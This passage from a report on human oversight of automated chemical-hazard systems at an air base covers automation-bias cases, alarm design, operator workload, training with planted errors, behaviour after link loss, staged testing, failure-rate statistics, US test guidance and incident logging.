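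The US Army responded by having crews keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would require a deliberate human step. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. A 2026 policy paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, describes what happened, drawing on work by John Hawley, who studied the Patriot for the Army. The tactical director ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare them. The system was in automatic mode, so making them ready caused it to engage. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

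The first crew accepted a wrong classification because they had not learned what the software's mistakes looked like. The second case happened partly because the director did not realise that the human step added as a safeguard would fire the missile. Building 7 could have the same problem if "resume normal operation" also reopened the intakes. Each command should do one thing, and its label should describe the physical result.

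People can also be wrong to distrust a machine. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. Kahn and colleagues cite it as a case of a crew under extreme stress rejecting correct output from their own combat system. Training people to be suspicious of everything would therefore only replace errors of too much trust with errors like this one.

### Does human-on-the-loop oversight collapse?

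Americans for Responsible Innovation uses the Patriot cases to argue that "human on the loop" oversight "collapses under realistic operational conditions". It says operators trust the machine too much, have too little time and end up approving decisions the machine has already made. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defensive systems.

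The proposed five-second minimum does not fit the evidence very well. The paper says that people need about three seconds to build even minimal awareness and keep gaining it until about seven. It also says that the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless at ten seconds or less, and a five-second minimum would still leave operators in that range. The exemption would probably cover the Patriot, which supplies the paper's main examples. In the Tornado case, the paper puts the time from detection to impact at less than ten seconds, while the British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. If the inquiry is right, the crew's main problem was a lack of good information, and five guaranteed seconds would not have helped.

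"Collapses" also overstates the experimental results. Cadets with 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft resisted wrong advice more than 90% of the time, but they could see the aircraft themselves and had answered before the advice arrived. The Patriot crew had little evidence except the system's own tracks. The difference suggests that supervision depends heavily on people having separate evidence, and that extra time helps little without it.

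The group's argument applies to hazard systems in one important respect, because a duty officer with 55 seconds and no view of the fence is in much the same position as a Patriot crew. Calling that officer a safeguard would be misleading, and risk calculations should not rely on the officer's veto.

Failed supervision of a missile battery may kill an aircraft crew, whereas a needless vent closure does little harm. The commander can therefore accept weak supervision of the vents, but not of an evacuation or a robot that sprays decontaminant near people. Before either of those actions, the machine should wait for approval from someone with independent evidence and enough time to examine it.

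*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) cites research suggesting that automation may handle a failure better when time is critical, while a person should usually take over in other cases.

### What the officer should see

An alarm screen should help the officer find reasons to disagree with the software. A red box reading "CHLORINE: 95% CONFIDENCE" doesn't do that. Fifteen seconds after gas reaches the detector, the screen for Building 7 could show the following.

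| Item | Example | Mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Detector 3 at 1.4 ppm; detectors 2 and 4 clear; live camera picture | A lorry idling beside one detector |
| Forecast range | About 1 ppm at the intake, probably between 0.2 and 5.4 | Treating a rough forecast as a measurement |
| Rule in use | Chlorine rule for Building 7, valid until 30 October; closes intakes only | An expired approval or an action outside the rule |
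| Time left | Gas due in 85 seconds; dampers closed in 30 | Starting a check that cannot finish in time |

The range applies the earlier error factor of 5.4 in both directions, which covers the true value about nine times in ten.

The screen should also distinguish "clear" from "no data", and show how old each reading is. Showing the share of past alarms that were real would help too, because an officer who sees "2 of the last 200" is less likely to assume that a sensitive detector's alarms are usually right.

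For slower decisions, the software could show the camera feed and raw readings first, and display its assessment only after the officer has entered one. This copies the condition in which the cadets did well. It takes extra time, so it suits an evacuation better than a vent closure.

Disagreeing with the system should take no more effort than agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when the correction took extra work. The earlier suggestion that an officer should give a reason for each veto would add such work. A text box would discourage the officer from objecting, whereas a few large buttons, such as "detector test" and "visible exhaust", would record the reason with a single press.

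Sound and vibration can reach an officer who is looking elsewhere. Wang and colleagues' results make a vibrating pager or armband worth trying, but it should carry only urgent messages, because people will take it off if it also buzzes for low batteries.

### How many systems one person can supervise

How many robots one operator can supervise depends on how often each robot needs help and for how long. A common estimate, known as fan-out, divides the time a robot can run unattended by the time each intervention takes, and adds one. If each robot runs for 525 seconds and then needs 75 seconds of attention, the estimate is 525 ÷ 75 + 1, or 8 robots.

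That is the most one person could manage if the robots needed attention one at a time. In an emergency, several will need it at once, because the same cloud can set off several alarms. At the air base, the software and dampers need 45 seconds and the officer needs 75 seconds for each building. If one officer has to approve every closure in turn, the last building needs much more warning than the first.

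| Buildings in the queue | Warning needed | Detector distance in a 4 m/s wind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 seconds | 480 m |
| 2 | 195 seconds | 780 m |
| 3 | 270 seconds | 1,080 m |

One officer can probably handle the average night, but staffing should be based on the worst few minutes. The alternatives are to group the buildings under one decision, add a second officer or approve the closures in advance.

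Better software does not always reduce the amount of checking operators must do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out long tasks, cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A plausible explanation is that one system was better at indicating which of its answers were doubtful. Buyers should therefore ask both how accurate a system is and how much human checking it needs to reach the required reliability.

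### Shifts, suits and tiredness

Staffing a post day and night takes 168 hours a week. At 40 hours each, that requires 4.2 people before allowing for leave, illness and training, so a base should probably plan for at least five or six. If it has only three, the accountable commander has approved either long shifts or hours when nobody staffs the post.

Tiredness can impair people as much as alcohol. In *Fatigue, Alcohol and Performance Impairment*, Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid (1997) tested how well 40 people could follow a moving target on a screen. After 17 hours awake, they did about as badly as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the legal limit for driving in many countries. An officer who gets up at seven in the morning and then works a night shift has been awake that long by midnight.

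Protective clothing adds to the problem. A mask narrows the wearer's view and muffles speech, thick gloves make small buttons hard to press, and a sealed suit traps heat. Nino calls using hand-held detectors time-intensive and physiologically burdensome, which is one reason to send a robot, but the robot's operator may also be wearing a suit.

Designers should time operators in the protective clothing they will wear on duty. If a mask and gloves increase the officer's decision time from 75 seconds to 110, approval needs 155 seconds of warning, and the detector has to be at least 620 metres away in a 4 m/s wind. A control room with filtered air would let the officer work without a mask and drink water, and it might cost less than moving the detectors.

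### Training on wrong outputs

Operators learn to trust the system from demonstrations in which everything works, but they also need to see it fail, sometimes without triggering a warning. For Building 7, an instructor could reverse the wind reading, freeze a detector at zero, load last month's rule or make the system identify exhaust as chlorine. Officers should have to explain what is wrong and cite the evidence that revealed it. Otherwise, if every case contained an error, they could pass by rejecting everything.

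Operators need this training more when their system works well. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Schraagen describes a related problem, the automation conundrum: the better the automation, the less likely people are to be able to take over when it fails. People also lose skills they no longer use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes software developers who become so distant from AI-written code that they struggle to fix even simple problems. Officers should therefore occasionally close the dampers by hand and plot a hazard area on a paper map.

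To keep screeners alert, airports use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, then identifies them to the screener as artificial. Screeners therefore see weapons more often and get immediate feedback. The air base could similarly insert staged alarms into ordinary shifts.

An officer may mistake a real alarm for a drill. Officers should therefore respond to every alarm as if it were real, and the software should wait until afterwards to reveal that an alarm was staged. This works for vents because the dampers can actually close during a drill. For an evacuation, the system has to intercept the order before it reaches the public, and someone must test this safeguard before the drill. Officers also need to know that drills make real releases seem more common than they are. Otherwise, after a month of drills in which half of the alarms were real, they might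 evacuate a building because of a passing lorry.

Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews suggest that a visible failure can make people more careful. One interviewee described being "snapped" back to attention when an AI cited an article that did not exist. It is less certain that this care lasts, so a short exercise every month is probably better than one long course a year.

### When nobody can reach the machine

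These measures work only if the operator can still contact the machine. A drone like the SkyRaider keeps flying when it loses its link, so the operator's last chance to control the flight may be before launch.

Schraagen's idea of bounded autonomy is well suited to a machine that may lose contact. The bounds have to cover at least where the machine can operate, for how long and what it can do.

| Limit | Survey drone | Decontamination robot |
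|---|---|---|
| Area | A mapped boundary with a margin for position errors | One marked vehicle bay |
| Time without contact | 10 minutes, then return or land at an agreed place | 30 seconds, then stop spraying |
| Actions without contact | Fly, measure and record | Stay still and keep recording |
| When contact returns | Send the stored readings with their times | Wait for an operator to restart it |

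Each limit must work with whatever systems the machine still has. A drone that loses satellite navigation as well as its link has to estimate its own position. If the estimate drifts by 2% of the distance flown, the drone could be 100 metres off after 5 kilometres, so its programmed boundary should lie at least 100 metres inside the real one. The time limit is more dependable than the boundary because an onboard clock doesn't need satellites or radio, but a drone flying at 10 metres per second can still cover 6 kilometres in 10 minutes.

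Landing isn't always safe either, since a drone could come down on a road or in a contaminated area that nobody can enter. The operator should choose landing places before launch and check that the drone has enough battery to reach them.

The commander's map needs to show which areas the drone has not reported on. If the drone loses contact halfway through a survey, the rest of the area should be marked as unknown, because a blank patch is easy to mistake for clean ground. Readings that arrive late should show when they were taken. A cloud in a 4 m/s wind moves 2.4 kilometres in 10 minutes, so a commander relying on an old reading could send a platoon into gas that has moved since the drone flew past.

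An enemy can also jam the link. If a robot gains extra powers whenever it loses contact, the enemy can decide when it has them. Losing the link should therefore never allow the robot to do more than a person has already approved.

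## Testing the whole arrangement and reviewing what it did

A detector, a rule and a duty officer can each pass their own tests and still fail when used together. Suppose maintenance staff at the air base replace the fence-line detector near Building 7 with one that reports chlorine in milligrams per cubic metre (mg/m³). The software still expects parts per million (ppm), and 1 ppm of chlorine is about 2.9 mg/m³, so it closes the intakes at about a third of the intended concentration. False alarms increase, and after a few weeks the officers stop checking the camera. Testing each part separately won't reveal the problem, because the detector is accurate, the rule is unchanged and the officers passed their training.

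Small weaknesses also add up. If four parts each work 95% of the time and fail independently, all four work at once only about 81% of the time.

Schwaiger and colleagues had this kind of problem with their Austrian robot. Its onboard computer had trouble running detailed 3D mapping alongside its other work, so they added a simpler 2D map for navigation. The tool that checked whether the software was running also put a heavy load on the computer at start-up, and in the field trials they limited it to one check every five seconds. In a wind of 8 metres per second, the dampers at Building 7 finish closing only 5 seconds before the gas arrives, and a slightly overloaded computer would use up that margin.

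### Five stages, from old records to real alarms

The cheapest and safest tests should come first.

| Stage | At Building 7 | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Run last year's detector and weather records through the software with the dampers disconnected | Missed releases, because the year probably had none |
| Simulation | Run thousands of invented releases, some with broken detectors or wrong wind data | Problems the simulator's designers didn't think of |
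| Field trial | Release a harmless tracer gas upwind and time the real dampers | Rare failures, because each run is expensive |
| Exercise | Have the real duty officer and commander respond to staged alarms | How people behave when they aren't expecting a test |
| Limited use | Let the software act on real alarms with restricted authority | Performance in a real release, unless one happens |

A year of records from 20 detectors should contain about 73 false alarms. Testers can replay these records to measure how often two detectors give false alarms together, which determines whether a second alarm adds much evidence.

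In the field trial, a chlorine detector won't respond to a tracer such as sulphur hexafluoride, so testers have to put a tracer analyser beside it and feed the analyser's readings to the software. They test the chlorine detector separately with a small amount of calibration gas. A dilute tracer also doesn't sink and spread along the ground as a large chlorine release does.

If a stage reveals a fault, the corrected system should go back to replay, because the correction may have broken something else.

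### What the Galway simulations tested

A team at the National University of Ireland Galway built the simulated train incident described earlier with a game engine. *A Virtual Testbed for Critical Incident Investigation* (Smyth, Abinesh and colleagues, 2018) explains that real-world training and deployment can be costly and are sometimes not feasible. In the simulation, several drones divide a rectangular area into grid points and photograph each one. The software revises its estimate of the threat as evidence arrives. For example, damaged vegetation might indicate either radiation or a chemical, so a drone with a radiation sensor could fly low over the area to help determine which.

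This work shows that the programs can exchange information and run a survey together. The message format also works with real drones, which should make later field tests easier. But the route planner simply sends each drone to a nearby point that no drone has visited. The team left drone breakdowns and uncertain battery life for a later version.

Smyth and colleagues trained the neural network that labels objects on images of the virtual scene, and their published example shows it finding a train and a truck in another virtual image. They cite research on self-driving cars in which training on synthetic images transferred well to real ones, but a damaged chemical drum in the rain may be harder to recognise than a car. They report no trial with an incident commander and no measurement of whether the tools led to faster or better decisions.

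A buyer could make a simulation more demanding by having a separate team build the test scenes. Otherwise, the simulator and the software may be built on the same mistaken assumptions.

### What the UGV-CBRN field trials tested

The Austrian trials covered three scenarios, two of them with a real radiation source. In an empty production hall, the team hid a cobalt-60 source under a pile of bricks near an exit. The robot's radiation map showed the source and the shielding effect of the bricks. The team also had the robot sample a powder there and grip a valve about 100 millimetres across. The second trial, in the corridors of the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, tested navigation and mapping. The robot got through passages with only centimetres to spare, but it didn't fully map the cramped turbine rooms. In the third trial, an operator steered the robot outdoors towards an unobstructed caesium-137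 source.

Schwaiger and colleagues present these as demonstrations of individual capabilities. They don't report the distance between estimated and true source positions, the number of attempts at each task, a comparison with a human team, or a trial of the routine that brings the robot back when it loses its connection.

These limits are reasonable for a research prototype, but they leave a buyer with little evidence about a complete mission. A useful next trial would have the robot find a source, take a sample, lose its connection and recover, and then report to a commander who must decide whether to send people in.

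### Exercises with bad information

Jędrasiak wants services to run exercises in which they deliberately give the system missing, late and wrong data. His examples include contradictory reports, a failed sensor, an outdated inventory of a chemical plant, poor communications, a false claim on social media and a change in the weather. The exercises should test whether the system identifies what is missing or uncertain in its information, not whether it produces an attractive map.

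In a test at the air base, the inventory might list a chlorine store as empty when it was refilled last week. The duty officer, the commander and the police who control the public road should take part at full speed. Some inputs should be correct, as in the officers' training.

Jędrasiak describes six levels of maturity for a service that adopts such tools, with AI support for staff at level 5 and validation through exercises at level 6. A service that followed these levels literally would give commanders AI briefings before anyone had tested the briefings with misleading data. He also recommends testing a small version against realistic scenarios and adjusting it after exercises, which is the safer order.

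### Widening the software's authority

The base commander could widen the software's authority in four steps, signing a separate approval for each.

1. The software records what it would have done, and the duty officer closes the intakes by hand.
2. It proposes a closure and waits for approval.
3. It closes the intakes by itself during working hours, when engineers are on site.
4. It closes them by itself at any time.

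Prolonging the early steps of the trial leaves the occupants less well protected, because in a wind of 4 metres per second a closure that waits for approval finishes 20 seconds after the gas arrives. But three months with 20 detectors should produce only about 18 alarms, nearly all of them false. The commander therefore needs staged alarms to learn anything about missed releases, and three uneventful months would not prove that the software works.

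### What to measure

Jędrasiak argues that validation should be operational as well as statistical, because errors differ in their consequences. One error might send responders into a toxic cloud, while another might delay a public warning or cause a needless one. The first six rows below adapt his measures to the base, and the last three measure human oversight.

| Measure | How to take it | How it can mislead |
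|---|---|---|
| Time from first signal to alert | From the detector's first rise to the officer's alarm | An average hides the slowest cases |
| Missed events | Share of staged releases with no alert | A detector that sounds constantly misses nothing, so report false alarms too |
| Overlap of predicted and measured zones | Compare the forecast with tracer readings on the ground | A huge predicted zone covers everything |
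| Responder exposure | Minutes people spend in the hazard area, compared with a team without the system | It also falls if nobody goes in to rescue casualties |
| Completeness of the record | Share of actions a reviewer can reconstruct from the log | A complete log can have wrong times |
| Robustness to missing data | Repeat a scenario with a third of the detectors switched off | The test may leave out the one detector that matters |
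| Planted errors caught | Share of deliberate faults the officer identifies | An officer who objects to everything scores 100% |
| Time to stop an action | From the officer's command until the equipment physically stops | The screen may say "stopped" first |
| Time to cancel a false warning | Until the correction reaches everyone who received the warning | Posting a correction online doesn't reach every phone |

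Jędrasiak also proposes measuring how long it takes to send reconnaissance after an alert, how well the system ranks places to sample, and whether operators accept it. Acceptance results need careful interpretation, because operators may like a system they have stopped checking. He sets no target values, so the commander has to choose them before the tests begin.

Small samples are a problem here too. An officer who catches 18 of 20 planted errors scores 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Testers should combine results from several officers and repeat the test over the year before drawing firm conclusions.

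### What 300 safe runs prove

Suppose the system completes 300 independent test runs without an unsafe action. If the true chance of an unsafe action on each run is p, the chance of n safe runs in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A system that acts unsafely in 1% of trials has about a 4.9% chance of completing 300 trials without an unsafe act. Passing the test therefore supports the claim that the failure rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence, in line with the rule of three, but not that it is much lower.

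| Failure rate to rule out | Safe runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Whether 1% is acceptable depends on how often the system acts. With about 73 alarms a year across the base, a 1% failure rate would mean an unsafe action roughly every 16 months. Testers also have to define "unsafe" beforehand. At Building 7, the definition should include failing to close the intakes during a release and reopening them too early. A test plan that allows one failure needs 473 runs to support the same 1% limit. Testers should choose the plan in advance so that they can't keep adding runs until the result looks good.

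The runs must also be independent. If testers run each of 10 scenarios 30 times, and the software responds identically to every repeat of a scenario, they have 10 useful results. Ten successes rule out only failure rates above about 26%.

The result applies only to conditions like those in the test. If 240 runs take place by day and 60 at night, the night-time failure rate could still be as high as 4.9%. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), the possible combinations of weather, terrain, surrounding activity and enemy action could easily number in the billions or trillions. No test programme can cover them all, so testers have to choose runs that include the most dangerous conditions as well as the most common.

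Simulation can provide 30,000 runs cheaply, but the failures recorded are those that occur in simulation, so field trials are needed to show that the simulator resembles the base.

### Current US guidance

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the main US military rules for operational testing, which checks whether a system works for its intended users in realistic conditions. The manual covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and may have changed since.

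The manual requires a set of test data that the developers never see. This set must allow for erroneous inputs and contain conditions unlike those in the training data, and it should grow over time. Testers must also evaluate how often the system does something unintended, how well users can predict its actions, and whether they recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Planting errors would test that last ability directly. The manual sets no maximum failure rate. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until testing methods mature. It would therefore not cover a language model that summarises reports for a commander.

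The Department of Defense published two guidebooks on testing during development in 2025. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), released in February, covers AI. The second, released in September, covers autonomous systems and warns that subsystems may appear to perform well separately but fail when combined. Its advice isn't binding, and it excludes both automatic systems without complex rules and decision aids that don't physically act. It therefore covers a military decontamination robot, but not a damper that follows one fixed threshold or a hazard map that only advises a commander.

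Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons, but the September guidebook recommends applying the directive's testing principles to all autonomous systems as good practice. These principles include testing later changes to check that they haven't weakened critical safety features.

In 2026 the department, which now also uses the name Department of War, issued a manual on cyber testing during development that applies to all its systems (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*). Hazard systems need such tests because an attacker who forges a detector reading can close a building's vents or keep them open.

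These methods are not yet settled. The department acknowledges on its web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that many AI components are difficult to test comprehensively and that the necessary tools are still emerging.

### What the record must contain

Jędrasiak wants every alert to create a log with the data used, the version of the model or rule, the system's confidence and a statement of uncertainty. The log should also show who operated the system, how they checked the alert, what the commander decided and what a later review found.

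An automatic closure needs some further entries, because nobody decides on it at the time:

- the pre-authorisation, with its author and expiry date
- the action the planning software requested, and whether the checker allowed it
- the position of the dampers, measured at the dampers
- the result from an independent air sampler at the intake

The base should also keep detector readings from periods without an alert, so that reviewers can look for releases that the system missed. All the clocks must agree, since a camera clock that is 40 seconds slow could make a careful officer appear to have acted before looking. A copy of the log should go to someone outside the duty office, so that the people under review can't alter it.

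### A false alarm at 2:14 in the morning

This invented log records a false alarm at Building 7 in a wind of 4 metres per second.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 02:14:10 | Detector 3 has read 1.4 ppm for five seconds; detectors 2 and 4 are clear; detector 3 passed its self-test at 00:05 |
| 02:14:15 | Model version 5.2 forecasts 1 ppm at the intake, with a range of 0.2 to 5.4 |
| 02:14:15 | Checker allows closure under chlorine rule, edition 4; base commander approved it on 30 September, valid until 30 October; duty officer called |
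| 02:14:45 | Dampers closed and fans stopped |
| 02:15:30 | Duty officer sees a lorry idling beside detector 3 and selects "visible exhaust" |
| 02:17:00 | Lorry has left; all detectors below 0.1 ppm |
| 02:22:00 | Five minutes of clean readings; software displays "reopening permitted" without a sound |
| 02:31:00 | Duty officer notices the message and orders reopening |
| 02:31:30 | Dampers open |
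| 09:00:00 | Laboratory finds no chlorine in the intake sampler |

The reviewer should treat the closure and the late reopening as separate events.

Lorry exhaust set off the detector and caused the closure, but the approval had listed this weakness, so the detector behaved as expected. The model didn't cause the closure, because the detector reading alone met the rule for closing. The commander had chosen to act on one detector and had accepted up to five needless closures a month. If this was the second that month, nobody made a mistake. The commander is still responsible for that choice, and might reasonably ban lorries from stopping beside the detector.

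The reopening came nine minutes later than it could have. Without the 02:22 entry, the officer would probably be blamed. The log shows that the software displayed a silent message, so the main fault lies in the rule, which didn't specify how to alert the officer. The commander's office should add a sound to the message and test it.

A few different entries would have changed these findings.

| Different entry | Where the main fault would lie |
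|---|---|
| Detector 3 read 1.4 ppm with no lorry or gas nearby | Sensor |
| All detectors were clear, but the model forecast 1 ppm from a wrong estimate of the release | Model |
| A loud reopening alarm sounded for nine minutes, and the officer had no other emergency | Operator |
| It was the ninth needless closure that month, and the commander had renewed the rule without reading the reports | Commander |

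A reviewer can test the model's part by rerunning version 5.2 with the recorded inputs. If the forecast differs, either the log is incomplete or the software on the base isn't the version in the record.

### Who may suspend the system

Stopping one action should be easy, but suspending the whole rule needs more authority because it removes protection from everyone in the building. At Building 7, the duty officer could switch off the forecast trigger until the end of the shift and leave the detector trigger working. Only the base commander or a named deputy should be able to suspend the whole rule. The organisation that accredited the hazard model can also withdraw that accreditation. The checker would then ignore the model's forecasts, because the rule accepts only an accredited version of the model.

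The commander should also set conditions that trigger a suspension or an urgent review, such as a failure to close during a test, a gap in the log, or more than five needless closures in a month. Jędrasiak wants agencies to decide in advance who can downgrade an alert, request laboratory confirmation or approve a public warning. He also recommends separate software modules, so that staff can disable a faulty one and keep using the rest.

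The Department of Defense wants testers to support ways to disengage a system or return it to an earlier version or a safer mode. Returning to an earlier version isn't always safe. The old software may be designed for a detector that the base has since replaced, so engineers should test it with the current equipment before anyone needs it.

After a suspension, the commander should restore the software's authority in writing, once an independent tester has repeated the tests related to the fault. If nobody has found the cause, the software should go back to proposing closures for approval, even though some closures will be late.

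### Changes that require new tests

The manual makes the program manager responsible for listing the events that trigger new operational tests after a system enters service. For Building 7, the list might look like this.

| Change | Minimum response |
|---|---|
| New layout on the officer's screen | Repeat the planted-error test |
| New model version or retrained network | Repeat replay and simulation, then renew the accreditation |
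| New type or position of detector | Check the units and timing, then test everything from detector to dampers |
| New threshold or edition of doctrine | Run all input combinations through the checker; hold an exercise if anyone's role changes |
| New building or chemical store nearby | Check the forecast with a new tracer trial |
| New commander | Brief the commander and renew the approval; no new technical test |

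Automated tests make frequent updates practical, because a computer can replay hundreds of old cases overnight. But developers who have seen those cases may tune the software to pass them, so the tester needs to keep adding cases that the developers haven't seen.

A change of use is easier to miss, because nobody installs anything new. In the September guidebook's example, the US military designed a laser-guided bomb for fixed targets, and crews later used it against moving vehicles. At the base, an officer might start using the vent forecast to choose evacuation routes. The software would be the same, but its validation wouldn't cover that decision.

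Software that keeps learning in service can also change without an update. The Department of Defense warns that tests of such software show only how it behaves at the time, and that it may later forget rare but important situations that everyday operation doesn't include. At a base that expects one release in about 27 years, software that learned from daily readings would learn almost entirely from clean air and exhaust. The base should therefore turn off learning during operation, retrain the software separately and test the result as a new version.
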